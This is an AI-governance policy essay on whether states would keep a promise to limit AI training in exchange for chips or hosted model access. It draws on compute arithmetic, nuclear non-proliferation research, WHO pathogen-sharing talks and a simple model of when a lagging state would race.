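Suppose, as an illustration, that a state agrees not to train any model using more than 10²⁴ operations. In return, it can use 1,000 advanced chips for one year. At 8,760 hours per chip, that is 8.76 million chip-hours.

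Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that rate, 1,000 would cost roughly $31 million. If the chips last four years, that is about $7.8 million a year, or 89 cents per chip-hour. A commercial rental would probably cost more because it would also have to cover electricity, buildings, networking and staff.

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second in a standard number format, but real training runs achieve only part of that. If each chip averaged 400 trillion (4 × 10¹⁴), all 1,000 chips training one model for a year would complete about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 13 times the limit that the state accepted. The chips would reach each threshold in the two draft treaties well before the year ended.

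| Threshold | Operations | Time to reach it with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation begins (Miotti) | 10²¹ | 42 minutes |
| Approval and monitoring begin (Scher and colleagues) | 10²² | 7 hours |
| Ban on further training of existing models (Scher and colleagues) | 10²³ | 3 days |
| Ban on training new models (both drafts) | 10²⁴ | 29 days |

In return for accepting the limit, the state would thus receive enough chips to break it within a month. Scher and colleagues assume a faster rate because the chips would use lower-precision arithmetic, and at that rate the chips would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days.

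A donor could give fewer chips. About 79 running for a year would stay just under the limit, but that is less than a tenth of the 1,000 originally offered. Inspectors could instead monitor how the state used all 1,000 chips, as the Scher draft would require for a cluster of this size. They could also insist on slow connections between the chips. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections than running one, so the state could still run existing models for hospitals or schools.

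Hosted access avoids most of this problem because the chips stay with the supplier. At the January 2025 price of $20 a month, $7.8 million would buy about 32,500 ChatGPT subscriptions for a year. A government building its own services could instead pay by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Dennis and colleagues give a price of about $18 for sending a million tokens to one leading model of that time and receiving a million back. The same budget would cover roughly 434 billion tokens in each direction. Prices for a given level of ability were falling quickly, so the money would probably buy more today.

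The supplier could also end hosted access as soon as the state broke its promise. Hosted access might well be the better offer for a ministry that wants to translate textbooks or answer questions from rural clinics, but a ministry that hoped to train its own engineers and run its own systems would have much less left when the year of access ended.

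## Would an exchange of restraint for AI access hold?

A state could accept a limit on AI training, receive 1,000 advanced chips in return, and break the limit within a month. Civilian nuclear aid raises a similar worry, because the scientists and fuel plants that run a power station can also help make a bomb. Political scientists have tested whether countries that received this aid were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. No comparable data exist for AI, so these studies are the best available guide to what happens when suppliers share a dual-use technology.

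### Does sharing spread the danger?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely both to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced a security threat. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. After brief case studies of India and Pakistan, Fuhrmann concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

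Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that states were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons if the International Atomic Energy Agency had given them technical aid on the fuel cycle, the steps for turning uranium into reactor fuel and handling it after use. Sending aid through a body with its own inspectors therefore does not make the aid safe. But the finding concerns the fuel cycle and is little evidence about the Agency's work on cancer treatment or farming.

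A weakness of both results is that the desire for a bomb may come before the aid, since a government that secretly wants one has good reason to ask for civilian help.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked the narrower question of whether countries with nuclear power stations were more likely to seek weapons, using yearly data on each country from 1954 to 2000. Countries with a power reactor running or under construction started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51 per cent a year, against 0.20 per cent for the rest. Much of that gap disappeared once Miller allowed for wealth and industry. The odds were then 40 per cent higher for countries with reactors, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while having an industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. None of Miller's nine versions of the analysis showed a statistically significant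 effect of reactors, and in seven the estimate was slightly negative.

These percentages imply only about 15 new weapons programmes in the whole period, four of them in countries with a reactor running or under construction. A test with so few cases could miss a real effect, as Miller acknowledges.

Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Training and research equipment may carry a risk that a finished power station offsets by bringing in foreign suppliers, inspectors and spies. A power station also needs fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so most of the others had much to lose from sanctions. Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing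 that civil cooperation may "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's capacity to build weapons.

But supervision has limits. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable nuclear weapons programme in Iraq and judged that one would depend heavily on a foreign reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely in secret, and by the 1991 Gulf War it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon. Inspectors watching the AI chips a supplier delivered could likewise miss a second cluster the recipient bought from smugglers.

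Hosted access gives the recipient neither chips nor weights, but it still carries risks. A capable model's answers might help an attacker break into a hospital network or grow a pathogen, and Dennis and colleagues list this kind of misuse among the dangers of wider access. A customer can also use the answers to train its own model, a technique known as distillation.

The supplier can reduce these risks by checking who its customers are, refusing certain requests and closing accounts. As with fermenters, though, legitimate and hostile uses are hard to tell apart, since a vaccine laboratory may ask much the same questions as a weapons laboratory. Hosted access is better at preventing a country from acquiring the means to build AI than at preventing its people from misusing the AI they can access.

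### Joining a treaty and obeying it

Offering technology seems to help persuade governments to join treaties. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers would help only states that joined non-proliferation agreements. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, uses case studies of governments' decisions to argue that this condition persuaded governments to join, above all for the nuclear treaty.

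In *Membership*, a chapter on why states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Kaplow (2022) puts more weight on whether the treaty appeared to work than on access to reactors. Governments hesitate to give up nuclear weapons if their rivals might not do the same. They were readier to join once the treaty had many members, strong inspections and a record of enforcement. Kaplow finds that these signs of effectiveness explain the pattern of membership over time better than American pressure does. The two explanations are compatible, since a government could want both reactors and reassurance about its neighbours.

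It is much harder to show that members then behaved differently. Governments choose whether to join, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that some states that joined the treaty gladly had no interest in nuclear weapons, so their restraint doesn't show that the treaty changed their behavior. An AI agreement would have the same problem, because the states quickest to accept a training limit would probably be those with no plans to exceed it.

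Joining a treaty does not guarantee that a state will comply with it. The Soviet Union was among the original parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it ran a secret weapons programme, which Wasil and colleagues cite as a warning about verification. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

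More generous cooperation under Article X would hardly have prevented the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program. The Soviet Union had a large scientific establishment and was one of the countries that others expected to provide assistance. A benefit can restrain a state only if the state needs it and others can detect cheating and withdraw the benefit.

This is a serious problem for an AI exchange, because the United States and China would be the main suppliers and are also home to the leading developers. If Kenya and Peru accepted a cap on training runs in return for hosted access, they would give up runs they were unlikely to attempt soon, while the companies most able to build dangerous AI would carry on as before.

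It may still be worth seeking a promise of restraint from countries with no leading AI company, because restraint is easiest before a country has built anything. Carnegie Endowment (2017) discusses the same problem with American allies that want to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The case for offering them benefits to give up these plans rests on making the offer early, before they have invested too much to abandon them easily. Countries with no leading AI company can also undermine limits elsewhere, by reselling chips or by hosting data centres for foreign developers who want to escape the rules at home. Their promises would help to close these gaps if the United States and China accepted limits, but would achieve little otherwise.

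Dennis and colleagues are more optimistic. They write that similar "Grand Bargain" agreements have succeeded in other domains, citing Atoms for Peace. That programme began fifteen years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most suppliers did not insist on membership of non-proliferation agreements until after 1974, so for much of its early history it was a looser exchange than the one they have in mind.

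The wider nuclear record is better. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* counts four nuclear-armed states in 1963 and nine today, although dozens have the ability to build a bomb. It is unclear how much the offer of technology contributed to this restraint. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions deserve more credit than they get, because a government that gives in to the threat of sanctions is never recorded as having been sanctioned.

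Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) presents evidence that states are more likely to comply when they see few violations by other members. It is therefore reasonable to claim that grand bargains persuade states to join, but the evidence does not show that the benefits themselves produced the restraint. Many governments might care more about visible limits on American and Chinese companies than about a subscription to those companies' models.

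### Who would have to deliver?

Governments would sign an AI agreement, but private companies own most of the models. A company can raise its prices, withdraw an old model or leave a country, and it can end hosted access within minutes. Dennis and colleagues warn that a recipient that plans around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than before the agreement if a supplier withdraws them. This could happen to a health ministry that gave up its own software project, moved its clinics to a hosted model and then lost access.

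Companies' promises to share have not been very durable either. OpenAI began with a high cap on investors' returns, and any profits above it were to go to a non-profit organisation. By January 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets it weigh the public good against its shareholders' interests but doesn't oblige it to give any profits away.

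Negotiators at the World Health Organization are arguing over almost the same problem. Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left an annex unfinished. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and all countries would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from them.

Developing countries want drug makers themselves to be bound. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that virtually every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of talks in September 2026 asked for standard contracts with the companies. Pakistan, speaking for the Eastern Mediterranean region, rejected reliance on "voluntary contributions or goodwill assistance". The Africa Group wants each manufacturer to sign a contract before seeing any pathogen data. The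 European Union opposes such contracts, and its chief negotiator has criticised the demand as a "transactional approach". Indonesia replied that wanting to know what each side had committed to was not unusual. The talks continued into November, when governments said they aimed to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

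A contract of this kind would fill a gap in Article X, which binds governments but gives a laboratory no claim against a company that refuses its order. AI companies could sign similar contracts that specify an amount of access and a notice period before any cut-off.

Developing countries would probably find it harder to win commitments on access in AI talks than in the pandemic talks, where they can withhold samples and data that drug makers need. In AI talks, many would have little to withhold except a promise of restraint. A few have more leverage. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggests that India could demand access on its own terms because it is a huge market for technology companies and was OpenAI's second largest at the time.

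Even a signed contract would have to let the supplier suspend access for a state that breaks its training limit. The guarantee is weak if the supplier alone decides whether the limit has been broken, but suppliers will probably object to leaving that decision to an international body, as they did in the 1990s when developing countries wanted a body to review refused export licences.

### What the market already supplies

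An offer of access is a weaker incentive if a country can get the same thing without promising anything. Dennis and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times. The best downloadable models are now Chinese and only some months behind the strongest closed ones. If a government's hosted access were suspended, it would keep any good model it had on its own servers and lose only those months of improvements.

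For many tasks, using an older model makes little difference. A model from last spring can translate a textbook about as well as one from this autumn. The gap might matter much more to a bank defending itself against attackers who use the newest model. The access that markets and open models do not provide is mainly to the newest systems, which suppliers have the most reason to guard.

A free model is of little use to a school without reliable electricity. Many countries also lack fast internet connections, affordable devices and people trained to use AI tools. Price was probably never the main obstacle for a village without broadband, but it remains a barrier for some. In January 2025, a million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost about $18, which was about 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia.

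Given these gaps, donors could instead offer power lines, network connections and training, the help that poor countries most need. Dennis and colleagues regard basic digital infrastructure as promising and low in risk, and suggest that willing donors could start on it at once. But this kind of help is a rather weak basis for an exchange. It would do little to enforce restraint, since a donor can't take back a nurse's training or decently cut off a village's power. Donors could also pay for the work through ordinary aid, without asking for any promise about AI.

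### Conditions, dependence and racing

Many developing countries want not only access to AI but also technological self-determination, the ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit their own needs without undue outside control. Wiaterek and Snoeij doubt that benefit sharing will provide this. They find that earlier benefit-sharing efforts in health and space rarely corrected imbalances of power, and they expect sharing the benefits of AI to strengthen the United States and China unless other countries organise.

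The terms of an offer can make dependence worse. A supplier might forbid the recipient to develop competing models, or require it to use one company's cloud. Dennis and colleagues note that many technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol had restrictive intellectual property clauses, which made it harder for recipients to adapt green technology to local conditions.

Defenders of conditions can reply that an exchange without them is just aid or export promotion and does nothing for safety. The nuclear evidence supports a blunter reply, that dependence helps secure restraint. If Miller is right, countries with power reactors show restraint partly because they rely on imported fuel. A 1974 American government study listed "dependence on external supply" as one way to keep influence over foreign nuclear programmes. Suppliers would lose that influence if an AI exchange left recipients fully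 independent.

Some conditions on access reduce danger, such as inspecting a large cluster for banned training runs, and others merely serve the supplier, such as asking for votes at the UN. A rule allowing only the first kind would be hard to apply to a training limit, because such a limit also bans the recipient from developing competing models. The recipient can reasonably see the limit as a safety rule if the supplier observes it too, but if the supplier keeps training larger models, the limit also protects the supplier's lead, whatever its purpose.

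Sharing could also make an AI race more likely. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) in which shared technology narrows the gap between a leading state and a lagging one. The lagging state then has a better chance of winning and may enter a race it would otherwise have avoided.

A lagging state races if *pV* − *c* is greater than *B*, where *p* is its chance of winning, *V* is the value of winning, *c* is the cost of racing and *B* is the value of the benefits it keeps only by staying out. Suppose that winning is worth 100, racing costs 10 and the state would forfeit nothing by racing. With a 5 per cent chance of winning, it expects to lose 5 by racing and stays out. If shared chips and training methods raise its chance to 20 per cent, it expects to gain 10 and races. It would still stay out if racing meant forfeiting a benefit worth 15.

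Chips and training methods mostly raise *p*, while money and finished services mostly raise *B*. That favours hosted access, although a model that writes good code can help its user train another model, which raises *p* a little. If the state expects the supplier to cut it off even if it stays out of the race, *B* is close to zero. *B* also gives the state no reason to stay out if it expects to keep the benefit while racing. The calculation leaves out the leading state, which may respond to a shrinking lead by spending less time on safety tests.
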